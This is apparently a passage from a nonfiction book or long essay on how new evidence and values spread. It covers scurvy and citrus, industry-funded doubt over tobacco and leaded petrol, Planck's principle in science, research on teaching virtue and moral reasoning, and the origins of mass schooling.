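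In 1747 Lind ran a deliberate trial on twelve sailors with scurvy. He kept them on the same basic diet and gave each pair a different remedy: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a spicy paste, or two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the two men eating it was fit for duty and the other was recovering faster than any of the men on other remedies.

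Lind gave the trial only a few paragraphs in his 1753 treatise, which ran to several hundred pages, and he blamed scurvy largely on damp air that blocked the pores. He recommended heating citrus juice down to a syrup so that it would keep at sea, but this destroyed much of the vitamin C. Kenneth Carpenter's *The History of Scurvy and Vitamin C* (1986) describes how attention then turned to malt wort, an infusion of malted barley that contains almost no vitamin C. James Cook praised it after his voyages, on which scurvy killed hardly anyone, but he had carried so many remedies and taken on so much fresh food that nobody could tell which had worked.

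From the 1780s, the physician Gilbert Blane urged the Admiralty to issue lemon juice to sailors. In 1794 HMS *Suffolk* sailed to India, going 23 weeks without fresh provisions. The sailors received a daily ration of juice mixed into their grog, and the ship arrived with no serious scurvy. The Admiralty approved lemon juice the next year, and by about 1800 it was standard issue. Once the navy's leaders were convinced, they could order everyone else to comply, but no one had that power over Britain's surgeons.

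The navy then lost the cure without noticing. In the mid-nineteenth century it replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, whose juice protected far less well against scurvy, particularly after long storage. The navy had never known why lemons worked, so it could not tell that limes were a poor substitute. Steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop, so the change did no obvious harm until a British Arctic expedition suffered a severe outbreak in 1875–76. Many doctors concluded that citrus had never been the real cure and began to blame tainted meat. Robert Falcon Scott's men still got scurvy in Antarctica in the early 1900s. The confusion ended only after two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, produced the disease in guinea pigs in 1907, which gave scientists a way to test foods, and others isolated vitamin C around 1930.

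### When an industry pays for doubt

Nobody made money from scurvy. Cigarettes and leaded petrol had wealthy producers with a reason to prolong the argument.

In 1950, studies in Britain and the United States found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have been heavy smokers. In December 1953, after researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with tobacco tar, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met a public relations firm in New York. The next month they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to support research and saying there was no proof that smoking caused cancer. A tobacco company's 1969 memo included the line "Doubt is our product." *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes the companies' strategy as keeping the question looking open.

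Some of the doubt was sincere, or at least had a serious argument behind it. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who also advised the tobacco industry, suggested that the same genes might make people both smoke and develop cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues (1959) replied in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* that if smokers have nine times the cancer risk of non-smokers, and smoking is harmless, then the real cause must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found a gene or any other trait that came close to meeting this condition.

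Doctors were slow to agree that smoking causes lung cancer. Robert Proctor (2012), in *The History of the Discovery of the Cigarette–Lung Cancer Link*, cites a 1960 poll in which only a third of American doctors considered smoking a major cause of the disease, and 43 per cent smoked regularly. The US Surgeon General's report on smoking followed in 1964. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and the rate took about forty years to halve. Tobacco companies aren't to blame for all of that delay, because nicotine is addictive and many people who believed the report could not stop.

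People argued over lead in petrol almost from the start. General Motors' researchers found in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. In 1924 workers who made it began to hallucinate and die. Public health experts warned at a government conference in 1925 that exhaust fumes might slowly poison whole cities, but an official committee found no good reason for a ban and recommended more research. For the next four decades, most of that research came from Robert Kehoe, an industry-funded scientist. Kehoe argued that some lead in the body was natural and that critics had to prove harm at ordinary levels. Lead was by then so widespread that he had no unexposed people to compare his subjects with.

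The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged that assumption in 1965, estimating that typical Americans carried around a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors had. US regulators began to restrict leaded petrol in 1973, and the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Car makers had also gained a commercial reason to want unleaded fuel, because new cars needed catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants, and lead ruined the converters.

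Manufacturers also resisted the evidence on CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated in 1974 that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. The companies called this speculation, but many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and the government banned most of them in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that the springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent. Two years later, 24 countries signed a treaty in Montreal to halve CFC use by the end of the century. They later strengthened it to a complete phase-out.

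The treaty came before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, which is why policy precedes expert acceptance in the table. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stresses in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that governments acted under uncertainty. Several things made acting easier than it was for tobacco. Households could switch to a pump spray at almost no cost. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. The first cuts were modest, and the treaty allowed for tighter ones as evidence came in. We can't tell from one success which of these mattered most, but with both lead and ozone, resistance weakened once some powerful companies could profit from the change.

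### The 17-year figure

Many writers on health care say research takes 17 years to reach medical practice. The figure comes from Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren's 2000 paper, *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*. For nine procedures, including flu vaccination and breast screening, the paper compared the date of the landmark trial with the share of eligible patients getting the procedure some years later. Use grew by about 3.2 percentage points a year on average. At that rate, a procedure would reach half of eligible patients 15.6 years after its trial was published. Adding 1.4 years for journals to accept and publish the trial and for databases to list it gives 17.

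So the figure is the time until half of patients benefit, for nine procedures, assuming that use grows in a straight line from zero. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve instead, it could reach half of patients earlier or later.

*The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Zoë Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on the delay between medical evidence and its adoption. Few of the papers were comparable, because they measured the delay between different events. Several arrived at about 17 years by measuring different things, so their agreement was largely a coincidence. Averages also hid wide variation between treatments. Hardly any of the papers separated needless delay from the time that proper safety testing takes, which a health service would need to know before trying to shorten the lag.

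A newer estimate is similar and has clearer end points. *Revisiting Time to Translation* (Shahnaz Khan, David Chambers and Gila Neta, 2021) followed five cancer control practices, such as bowel cancer screening and HPV vaccination, from a landmark publication until half of eligible people were receiving them. This took 15 years on average, with a range of 13 to 21. Like the intervals for moral causes, this average excludes cases where adoption failed.

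### Does science wait for funerals?

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins mainly "because its opponents eventually die". This is the settled-dispositions model applied to scientists. If he was right, older scientists should accept new theories later than younger ones, and a field should change no faster than its members retire or die.

Planck's own career is a poor example of his principle. Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) recounts that leading physicists soon took quantum theory seriously because experimental results had made it necessary. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier adds that most chemists accepted Lavoisier's account of combustion within years after he completed it, although Joseph Priestley held out. Both accounts rely on cases that suit their argument, so systematic counts are more useful.

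*Planck's Principle* (Hull, Tessner and Diamond, 1978) records when British scientists accepted that species evolve, during the decade after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Those still opposed at the end of the decade were about ten years older on average than those who had accepted evolution, but age was a minor factor overall, and older converts had accepted it about as quickly as younger ones. According to Waggoner's *History of Evolutionary Thought*, almost all scientists who had studied the matter accepted evolution by about 1870. At the example country's rate of turnover, only about a sixth of a population is replaced in ten years, so most of these scientists must have changed their minds.

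Natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how evolution works, took another 50 to 60 years to win wide acceptance. Its opponents had scientific reasons. Physicists of the time thought the Earth was too young for such a slow process, an objection that Scientific American describes alongside the religious ones, and biologists had no theory of inheritance that explained how a useful variation could survive interbreeding. New evidence resolved both problems. The delay was long enough for nearly every scientist of 1859 to have died, so the dates alone would fit Planck's principle, but scientists can look stubborn when they are waiting for missing evidence.

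Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, and most geologists rejected it for half a century. According to NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, they quickly accepted it, in the form of plate tectonics, when decisive evidence from the sea floor appeared in the 1960s. In *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, Sobchuk and Beheim (2025) cite a study that found older geologists were keener on the new theory than younger ones, perhaps because their secure jobs made it safer to support. In *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980), Diamond found that year of birth explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in economic historians' acceptance of cliometrics, the use of statistics and economic theory in history.

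Fields without decisive experiments may behave differently. Sobchuk and Beheim applied a formula related to the replacement formula to the topics of 23,162 works of English-language fiction from 1850 to 1940. More of the change came from new authors arriving and old ones leaving than from authors switching topics during their careers. No observation can refute a novelist's choice of subject, and moral opinion may resemble fiction more than geology in this respect.

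*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) provides the best-known support for Planck. It compares the small research fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61, with similar fields whose leading scientists survived. In the 2018 revision of the working paper, publications by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, while those by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and came mostly from newcomers who drew on more recent work and did not build on the dead scientist's. The deaths came at more or less arbitrary moments, and the two groups of fields had followed similar paths beforehand, so this is good evidence that the deaths caused the change.

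The study of star scientists' deaths by Azoulay and colleagues is weaker evidence about persuasion than about who enters a field, because its data record who published, not what anyone believed. The star's opponents had apparently stayed away rather than tried and failed to convince people. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep outsiders out, and suggest that the prospect of challenging someone so eminent was enough to deter them. Where the star's close collaborators held influential positions, fewer outsiders entered even after the death. The newcomers generally did not overturn what the field believed. Azoulay and colleagues describe their contributions as many small revolutions that introduced new ideas without necessarily displacing the old ones.

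*Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans, *Science*, May 2026) followed 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. According to Steimer's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (2026), scientists became better at combining existing ideas in new ways as their careers went on, but less likely to produce "disruptive" papers. Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, reports that the paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before the scientist's first publication. The average age of the work scientists cite rises by about one month for each year of their careers.

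Scientists tend to cite older work as they age, but they also keep taking up newer work. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, by Cui, Wu and Evans, gives the average age of cited work as about eight years at the start of a career and twelve years after four decades. A scientist who began in 1980 would then have been citing work from around 1972, and by 2020 work from around 2008, whereas one who behaved as Planck described would still have been citing work from the 1970s.

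The finding about disruption depends on an index of how later papers cite a given one. If i later papers cite it without citing any of its references, j cite both, and k cite only its references, then

D = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

A high score on the disruption index is supposed to mean that a paper has replaced what came before. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) points out that a paper with only three citations can score 0.33 if two of the citing papers cite none of its references and the third cites at least one. In the study's own data, Iraq and Nigeria have the highest shares of disruptive papers, at 57.5 and 56 per cent. China's share is 26.9 per cent, although its scientists are at almost the same average career stage. Iraqi scientists may cite local work where others would cite the international literature. *Generalization and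 the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also concludes that earlier results about ageing scientists may be weak evidence of who produces paradigm-shifting research.

American papers cited slightly older work than British ones after mandatory retirement for American professors ended in 1994, and the *Science* study attributes the difference to that change. Larrègue and Gingras extended the series and found that the age of cited work had been rising in both countries for decades, with no visible break after 1994. This seriously weakens the case for bringing compulsory retirement back. It doesn't undermine the finding that researchers cite older work as their careers progress, but citing older papers is very different from refusing to accept new ones.

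Scientists of the same age also differ from one another, which counts against a simple rule about age. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) found that scientists who kept moving into new fields were about as disruptive late in their careers as specialists were at the start, though this result relies on the same disputed index. Older scientists can also help new ideas spread. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative* reports that young biomedical researchers are more open to new ideas, but that mid-career researchers' ideas spread further because those researchers know more people.

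The direct tests suggest that most scientists, whatever their age, change their minds when the evidence is strong. But eminent scientists seem to slow the arrival of new people and questions, so Planck was closer to right about what scientists choose to work on than about what they can be persuaded to believe.

### The case for waiting

Some delay is useful because many new claims are wrong. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 new treatments, of which 100 work. Their studies give positive results for 80 per cent of the treatments that work and 5 per cent of those that don't. That produces 80 real successes and 45 false ones, so if a hospital adopted all 125 at once, 36 per cent of them wouldn't work. If it waited for a second, independent study of the same quality, about 64 real successes and 2 false ones would remain. But patients would wait longer for those 64, and 16 treatments that work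 would fail the second test.

These proportions are invented, but real ones are not reassuring. *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) examined 45 famous studies that had reported an effective treatment. Later research contradicted seven of them and found weaker effects for another seven. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) examined 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them, the practice was no better than a previous or simpler alternative, or was worse. Researchers tend to test practices they already suspect, so the proportion is probably lower among all established practices.

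Caution has sometimes prevented a disaster. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. It was already on sale in Europe, where it caused severe deformities in thousands of babies before its makers withdrew it in 1961. But caution can also delay sound work. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* recounts that critics doubted Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map of the brain for several decades because they could not see the fine distinctions he had drawn. Researchers still use the map.

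Waiting filters out errors only if somebody uses the time to run tests. The navy learned little about fresh lemon juice in the four decades after Lind's treatise because it hardly tried any. When Covid-19 arrived, many doctors began prescribing hydroxychloroquine on weak evidence. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled more than 11,000 hospital patients between March and June 2020. Results released within two weeks of each other in June showed that hydroxychloroquine did not help and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The health service approved dexamethasone for those patients the day its result was announced.

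## Why abstract values are harder to teach than practical skills

A hospital can teach a doctor to prescribe a new drug in a few minutes. If parents and schools could teach honesty or fairness as reliably, a new moral idea could reach most of a country in the time one cohort takes to go through school. People have doubted whether virtue can be taught since ancient Athens. At the start of Plato's *Meno*, a young nobleman asks Socrates whether people become virtuous through teaching, practice or nature.

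Socrates replies partly by pointing to the sons of great men. The statesman Themistocles had his son Cleophantus trained to ride so well that he could stand upright on a horse and throw javelins, but nobody thought Cleophantus as good a man as his father. Plato's other examples include Aristides and Pericles, who also gave their sons the best teachers in Athens, but the sons did not become outstandingly good. These fathers would surely have passed on virtue if they had known how, since they took such trouble over the rest of their sons' education.

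The argument from great men's ordinary sons is weaker than it looks, because exceptional people tend to have less exceptional children in most respects. In Plato's *Protagoras*, the professional teacher Protagoras gives a better reply. Parents, nurses, neighbours and courts all teach virtue constantly, so no single teacher stands out, just as nobody can name the person who taught them Greek. If a city made everyone learn the flute, the best players' sons would often be mediocre, because talent varies, but even the worst would play far better than someone who had never had a lesson. On this view, the ordinary sons of great men are evidence that teaching can't make everybody outstanding, not that it has no effect.

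In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that intellectual virtue comes mostly from teaching, while moral virtue comes from habit. He thought people are born neither just nor unjust, but able to acquire the habit of justice. They become just by acting justly, much as builders learn by building. But someone who keeps building badly becomes a bad builder, so learners also need a teacher to correct their mistakes. If Aristotle was right, a lesson that only explains fairness won't make students fair.

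### Swimming and fairness

A child who can't swim sinks, so both child and teacher know whether the lessons have worked. Unfairness is often hard to see. A manager who promotes friends may sincerely believe they were the best candidates, and colleagues may have no way of checking. The swimmer also feels a bad stroke immediately, while the manager may go a whole career without hearing a complaint.

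Swimming teachers argue about technique but agree on what counts as staying afloat, whereas two conscientious schoolteachers can disagree about whether it is fairer to give all pupils the same help or to give more to those who are struggling.

A child who learns to swim in a pool can mostly use the same skill in a lake, although cold water and currents can cause trouble for someone who has only swum indoors. Fairness is harder to apply in new situations because sharing sweets, marking exams and hiring staff look nothing alike, and a person has to notice that each raises a question of fairness. Being fair also often means giving something up for somebody else's benefit, whereas swimmers benefit from their own skill.

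These are differences of degree. A toddler who snatches a toy, for example, gets quick feedback from the toy's owner. But in Rogers's terms, fairness has low observability and relative advantage, for much the same reasons that antisepsis did.

### The problem of transfer

Psychologists call applying what you learned in one setting to a different one "transfer", and it is weaker than most teachers would hope. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. They then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Most people failed to see this until the researchers mentioned that the story might help, and then most of them did, because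 they had understood the principle but had not recognised that it applied.

Students often fail to apply even physics and mathematics outside the classroom, as Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) note in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. They are more likely to apply a lesson when its connection to the situation is easy to spot. Moral lessons are harder to apply because people may prefer not to spot the connection. Someone who notices that a stranger needs help, for example, has to give it or feel guilty.

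In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 trainee priests and ministers to walk to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those told they had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who believed they were late. Some were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. Of these, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of those speaking about careers. Darley and Batson treated that difference as chance, but an experiment with 40 people could easily miss a real effect. Being in a hurry still mattered more than having the parable in mind.

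The largest early study of children's honesty had also found that it depended on circumstances. In the 1920s almost every American school was trying to build character, often with a code of conduct and clubs in which pupils practised it. Between 1924 and 1929, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested 10,865 young people in 23 communities, mostly aged about 10 to 14. According to *In Search of Effective Character Education*, a review published by the American educators' association ASCD, Hartshorne and May set up classroom situations in which pupils could cheat or volunteer to help others. Children who were honest in one situation were often dishonest in another, and rates of cheating varied widely between classrooms. Members of clubs that claimed to teach honesty were no more honest than other children. Hartshorne and May concluded that the usual ways of instilling ideals "probably do little good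 and do some harm".

Some philosophers have gone further and used these results to argue that character in Aristotle's sense hardly exists. *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* names the work of Hartshorne and May, and that of Darley and Batson, among the four studies on which this argument mostly rests. The numbers support a weaker conclusion. The average correlation between two of the honesty tests was about 0.23, so a child's result on one test accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in results on another. But a person's average over many occasions is much more stable. If k tests have an average correlation of r with each other, the correlation between the total score on those tests and the total on another k like them is

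kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.23 and nine tests in each set, this comes to 0.73. Some children really were more honest than others, but a teacher would have had to watch them in many situations to find out which.

### Teaching people to reason about values

Teaching a value can mean teaching people to reason about it, to profess it or to act on it. Most research on moral education has measured reasoning, because giving a written test is easier than observing how pupils behave.

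From the late 1950s, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg classified moral reasoning into six stages. At the first stage, people think about avoiding punishment, and at the second, about what they can get in exchange. At the third, they think about the approval of others, and at the fourth, about law and social order. At the last two, they appeal to principles by which they could judge the law itself. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man steals a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. A person's stage depends on the reasons they give, so someone who condemns the theft can score as highly as someone who defends it.

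Kohlberg thought that children advance by arguing with others whose reasoning is slightly ahead of their own. The evidence partly supports this. According to ASCD, classes that discussed dilemmas gained between a quarter and half of one of Kohlberg's stages in about 80 per cent of term-length studies. *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma, 1985) reviewed 55 studies that used the Defining Issues Test, in which people read a dilemma and rate how much various considerations matter. Discussing dilemmas produced modest gains, and courses of three to twelve weeks worked best. Adults aged 24 and over gained more than younger people. This is some evidence against a strict version of the formative-years hypothesis, although adults who sign up for such a course may be unusually willing to reconsider their views.

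A rival method, values clarification, asked teachers to keep their opinions to themselves, which avoided the problem of their disagreeing about the standard. Pupils followed a series of steps to discover what they already valued. Values clarification was far more popular than Kohlberg's method, and one handbook sold 600,000 copies. But ASCD reports that studies generally found no significant effect on anything they measured.

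Recent trials confirm that pupils can learn to reason better. Gasser, Preisig and colleagues (2026) assigned 41 Swiss primary-school classes, with 704 children aged about ten, either to ordinary language lessons or to lessons built around four children's books about friends who exclude somebody. Teachers in the second group learned to hand the discussion over to the children. *Improving children's collective and individual moral reasoning through small-group discussions* reports that by the end of the year the children in this group made about half as many unsupported claims. In essays on a new story, they gave about two-thirds more moral justifications than the other children, and more often weighed fairness against loyalty to friends. Their reasoning transferred to another story in another classroom, but the trial did not test whether they excluded anyone in the playground.

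Better moral reasoning does not reliably change behaviour. None of the dilemma studies in ASCD's review measured conduct, and other research had found only weak links between reasoning and conduct. In one study, children who reasoned at the second stage had more conduct problems than those at the first or third, so moving a child from the first stage to the second could temporarily worsen their behaviour.

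Programmes for young offenders are a harder test, because courts keep records of what participants do next. Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues (2025) combined 20 studies in *Effectiveness of moral developmental interventions for youth engaged in delinquent behavior*. The programmes raised moral judgment by 0.39 standard deviations, enough to put the average participant ahead of about 65 per cent of those who had not taken part. The effect on reoffending was 0.03, practically zero. Only two of the 20 studies measured both outcomes, so the two results come mostly from different programmes. Many young offenders also have problems that a discussion group can't fix, such as past abuse or poor impulse control.

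### Whether ethicists behave better

If studying ethics improved behaviour, people who have studied it for decades should behave better. Philosophers and political scientists score so highly on the Defining Issues Test that its designer used them to set the top of the scale, according to the University of Alabama's *About the DIT*. *The Behavior of Ethicists* summarises the results of Schwitzgebel and Rust's (2014) comparison of professional ethicists with other professors, mostly other philosophers.

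They used 18 measures, many of which didn't depend on asking people about themselves. They looked up voting records, counted the cups left behind in conference rooms and sent over 3,000 emails that appeared to come from students. Ethicists answered 62 per cent of the emails, other philosophers 59 per cent and professors in other subjects 58 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Fifteen of the 18 measures showed no significant difference. Two on charity gave mixed results, and one went against the ethicists, because borrowers failed to return 8.5 per cent of ethics books from academic libraries, compared with 5.7 per cent of other philosophy books.

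Ethicists did hold stricter views, especially on meat:

| Group | Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | Ate it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

The ethicists condemned eating meat three times as often as professors outside philosophy, but they were only slightly less likely to have eaten it, and no less likely than other philosophers. They were somewhat more likely to report being strict vegetarians, at 27 per cent compared with 20 and 14 per cent in the other two groups.

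When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 of the measures, ethicists broke the supposed norm in 20.8 per cent of observations and other philosophers in 21.1 per cent. This makes a large difference in everyday courtesy and public duty unlikely, but it doesn't show that studying ethics has no effect. The philosophers chose their own fields, and some may have taken up ethics because they found it hard to behave well. Studying it might then have brought their behaviour up to the average. All the research also came from one group, and returning library books may be a poor guide to how people act when the stakes are high.

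### Character programmes in schools

Schools that want better behaviour usually start with younger children and a whole-school programme. The US government funded a trial of seven such programmes, with more than 6,000 pupils in 84 schools (Education Week, 2010). The evaluators followed one group of pupils from about age 8 to 11, between 2004 and 2007. *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (Ruby and Doolittle, 2010) reports the results.

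The evaluators first pooled the seven programmes and made 60 comparisons between pupils in schools with a programme and pupils in schools without one. Two were statistically significant, fewer than the three or so expected by chance. They also made 420 comparisons for the programmes separately, of which 16 were significant, nine favourable and seven unfavourable, when 21 would be expected by chance. There was no good evidence that any of the programmes had improved the children's behaviour, social skills or schoolwork.

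The other schools also taught character, however. In some comparisons, around 70 per cent of teachers in programme schools reported an activity aimed at a particular character goal, compared with 20 to 36 per cent in the other schools. The trial therefore compared more character education with the usual amount, rather than with none. Education Week adds that the programmes did not change teachers' own habits, such as being polite in front of pupils or letting them help make decisions. If children learn mainly from what adults do, this could explain much of the failure.

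Reviews of many studies are more favourable. Brown, McGrath and colleagues (2023) combined 214 studies of character education, with more than 300,000 participants, and found an average benefit of 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of 59 per cent of it. *Education is Effective in Improving Students' Ethical and Moral Outcomes* (Basarkod and Cahill, 2024) reviewed 66 randomised trials with 9,978 students and also found improvements.

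These trials had about 150 students on average, and small trials are more likely to be published if they succeed. Many studies of this kind also measure something close to what the lesson taught, such as answers to a questionnaire about kindness. The large American trial is better evidence about what happens when ordinary schools adopt a programme and outsiders measure the results, though it was a single trial of seven programmes, and others may do better.

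### Lessons that changed behaviour

The best evidence that an ethics class can change what students do is an experiment that Eric Schwitzgebel, who had found so little difference between ethicists and other professors, published with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer in 2020. It involved 1,143 philosophy students at the University of California, Riverside. Half read a ten-page article arguing that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms, then discussed it for 50 minutes. The other half studied charitable giving. The researchers had campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were mostly meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the first group and did not change in the second.

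However, all the discussion leaders in the first group were vegetarians, and students could watch a film with footage from factory farms. Schwitzgebel and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 730 students in classes where most of the leaders ate meat and only half of the classes saw the film. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, whether or not they saw the film. Meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of these students' larger purchases, while the purchases of students outside the course did not change.

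In the second experiment, only 113 of the 730 students left usable receipts, and the researchers had not assigned students to the comparison group at random. Without the film, meat fell from 30 to 25 per cent of all purchases, a barely statistically significant change, and the larger purchases showed no detectable change. The students' opinions also poorly predicted what they ate. Among those who agreed that factory-farmed meat is unethical, 20 per cent of purchases after the class contained meat, compared with 26 per cent among the rest.

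Nobody knows how long the change lasted, because the pandemic closed the campus restaurants. Andrew Jalil and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment with economics students at Occidental College. After a talk on meat, climate and health, meat purchases dropped from about 58 to 54 per cent, then drifted back up over the academic year. But a longer follow-up, *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption among Students for 3 Years* (2023), reported a lasting reduction compared with students who had not heard the talk.

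Like a swimming lesson, a lesson about meat has several advantages that a course on justice mostly lacks. Students face the choice of what to eat within hours, recognise it easily, and can tell whether they followed the lesson. Philosophers who write about factory farming mostly agree that people should eat less of the meat it produces, and ordering a cheese sandwich instead of a chicken one is a small sacrifice.

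Another success involved hardly any moral instruction. In *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty* (2025), Abeler, Falk and Kosse studied a German scheme that pairs primary-school children with university students for a year. They randomly chose which children from poorer families could take part. The mentors cooked, played sports and made things with the children. About four years after the scheme ended, the researchers tested the children's honesty with a dice game in which children could gain by lying about the result, according to the German science news service idw. Children who had had a mentor lied less. The effect was strongest among those whose parents showed less warmth or trust, according to the University of Oxford's *New research reveals mentoring improves children's honesty years later* (2025).

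Aristotle would have expected a year with a decent adult to do a child more good than a lesson on honesty. But the mentoring experiment doesn't show whether the children copied their mentors or became more trusting because somebody paid attention to them.

Other successful programmes change what pupils expect of each other. Lessons on the dangers of drugs had long taught pupils about drugs with little effect on whether they took them. ASCD reports better results from programmes in which pupils practised resisting pressure and built a shared norm against drug use, although the effects faded with time. J-PAL, a research network that tests social programmes, reviewed 33 randomised trials in *Teaching Socioemotional Skills for a Safe and Supportive School Environment*. It found that teaching these skills works best when it also shifts norms among pupils, involves the most influential pupils,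 and has parents and teachers set an example. KiVa, an anti-bullying programme from Finland, tries to stop onlookers from admiring bullies. A trial of KiVa in 118 schools in England and Wales found a modest fall in the number of pupils who said they were bullied, according to the trade magazine Education Business.

As with the pledges against footbinding, a new norm makes doing the right thing less risky. A boy who defends an unpopular classmate is less likely to become the next victim if most of the class will back him.

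Kohlberg eventually came to a similar view and turned from individual reasoning to the rules that a school makes for itself. At the Cluster School in Massachusetts, pupils and teachers met to discuss rules on race relations, stealing, absence and drugs, and together enforced the ones they agreed on. Over four years behaviour improved in the first three areas, but not on drugs, where the pupils never agreed that they needed a rule. This was one small and unusual school with no comparison group, but the result on drugs suggests that giving pupils a say in the rules is not enough when they don't want a rule.

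### Where the contrast breaks down

Small children learn some abstract values easily. According to research reviewed by Gasser and colleagues, three-year-olds already understand that moral rules, unlike customs, apply even if an adult says otherwise. For example, they might accept that a teacher can allow pupils to eat with their fingers, but not that a teacher can make it right to hit someone. Most preschool children also reject unfair exclusion from a group.

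Children can state a rule before they act on it. In *I Should but I Won't* (2013), Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris gave stickers to children aged three to eight, who could share them with another child. Even the youngest said that people ought to share equally, but only the oldest tended to do so. The younger children kept more than half of the stickers and correctly predicted that they would. They already understood the value, so explaining it again would probably not have changed much.

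Schools also teach some practical skills with disappointing results. In *School-Based Driver Education for the Prevention of Traffic Crashes* (2001), Ian Roberts and Irene Kwan found no evidence that such courses reduce crashes, partly because they lead teenagers to get their licences earlier. The courses can teach someone to steer and brake, but whether a 17-year-old slows down with friends in the car depends on what he or she wants at that moment. Hand-washing is even simpler, yet hardly any of the birth attendants Gawande saw in India did it properly.

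It therefore matters less whether a lesson is abstract or practical than whether people recognise when to use it and want to use it then. Swimming is easy to teach partly because anyone who falls into deep water wants to swim.

Protagoras's comparison with Greek is also partly convincing. Children absorb the values of the adults around them without formal lessons. In a slave-owning family, they learned from how everyone spoke and behaved every day that slavery was normal. A teacher who told them otherwise for an hour a week would have been asking them to practise something that nobody at home practised. Any moral idea that most adults don't yet accept is harder to teach for the same reason, and most teachers don't accept it either.

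Most of the successful programmes promoted values that nearly all adults already profess, such as honesty and kindness. The classes on meat are closer to how a new moral idea spreads, since most of the students did not hold the view beforehand and most people around them ate meat. The students had one reading and one class, and about half also saw the film in class. This raised agreement by 17 percentage points and cut meat from 30 to 23 per cent of all purchases. The students were adults taking philosophy courses at one university in California, so a class of fourteen-year-olds might respond quite differently.

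## What schools can and cannot do to a population's political views

A national curriculum, unlike a single class on meat, reaches nearly every child for years, whether or not the family likes it, and a government can rewrite it. Many of the rulers who first paid for mass schooling seem to have hoped it would shape their subjects' political views.

### Why states built schools

*The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (Paglayan, 2021) found that in three-quarters of the countries that became democracies, most of the population already had access to primary school. Democracy did expand primary schooling in the remaining quarter. In Europe and Latin America, central governments first intervened in primary schooling an average of 107 years before their countries became democracies, and made it compulsory about 52 years before. This timing is evidence against a common explanation for mass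 schooling, that governments provide more primary schools once the poor can vote because the schools mostly benefit the poor and cost the rich taxes.

There is better evidence that schooling expanded because of rivalry between states than because industry needed educated workers. Wars between European countries predict school reforms. Industry's need for workers fits the Soviet Union in the 1930s, but Prussia began expanding its schools before it industrialised, and England, the first industrial country, lagged behind the rest of Europe in schooling.

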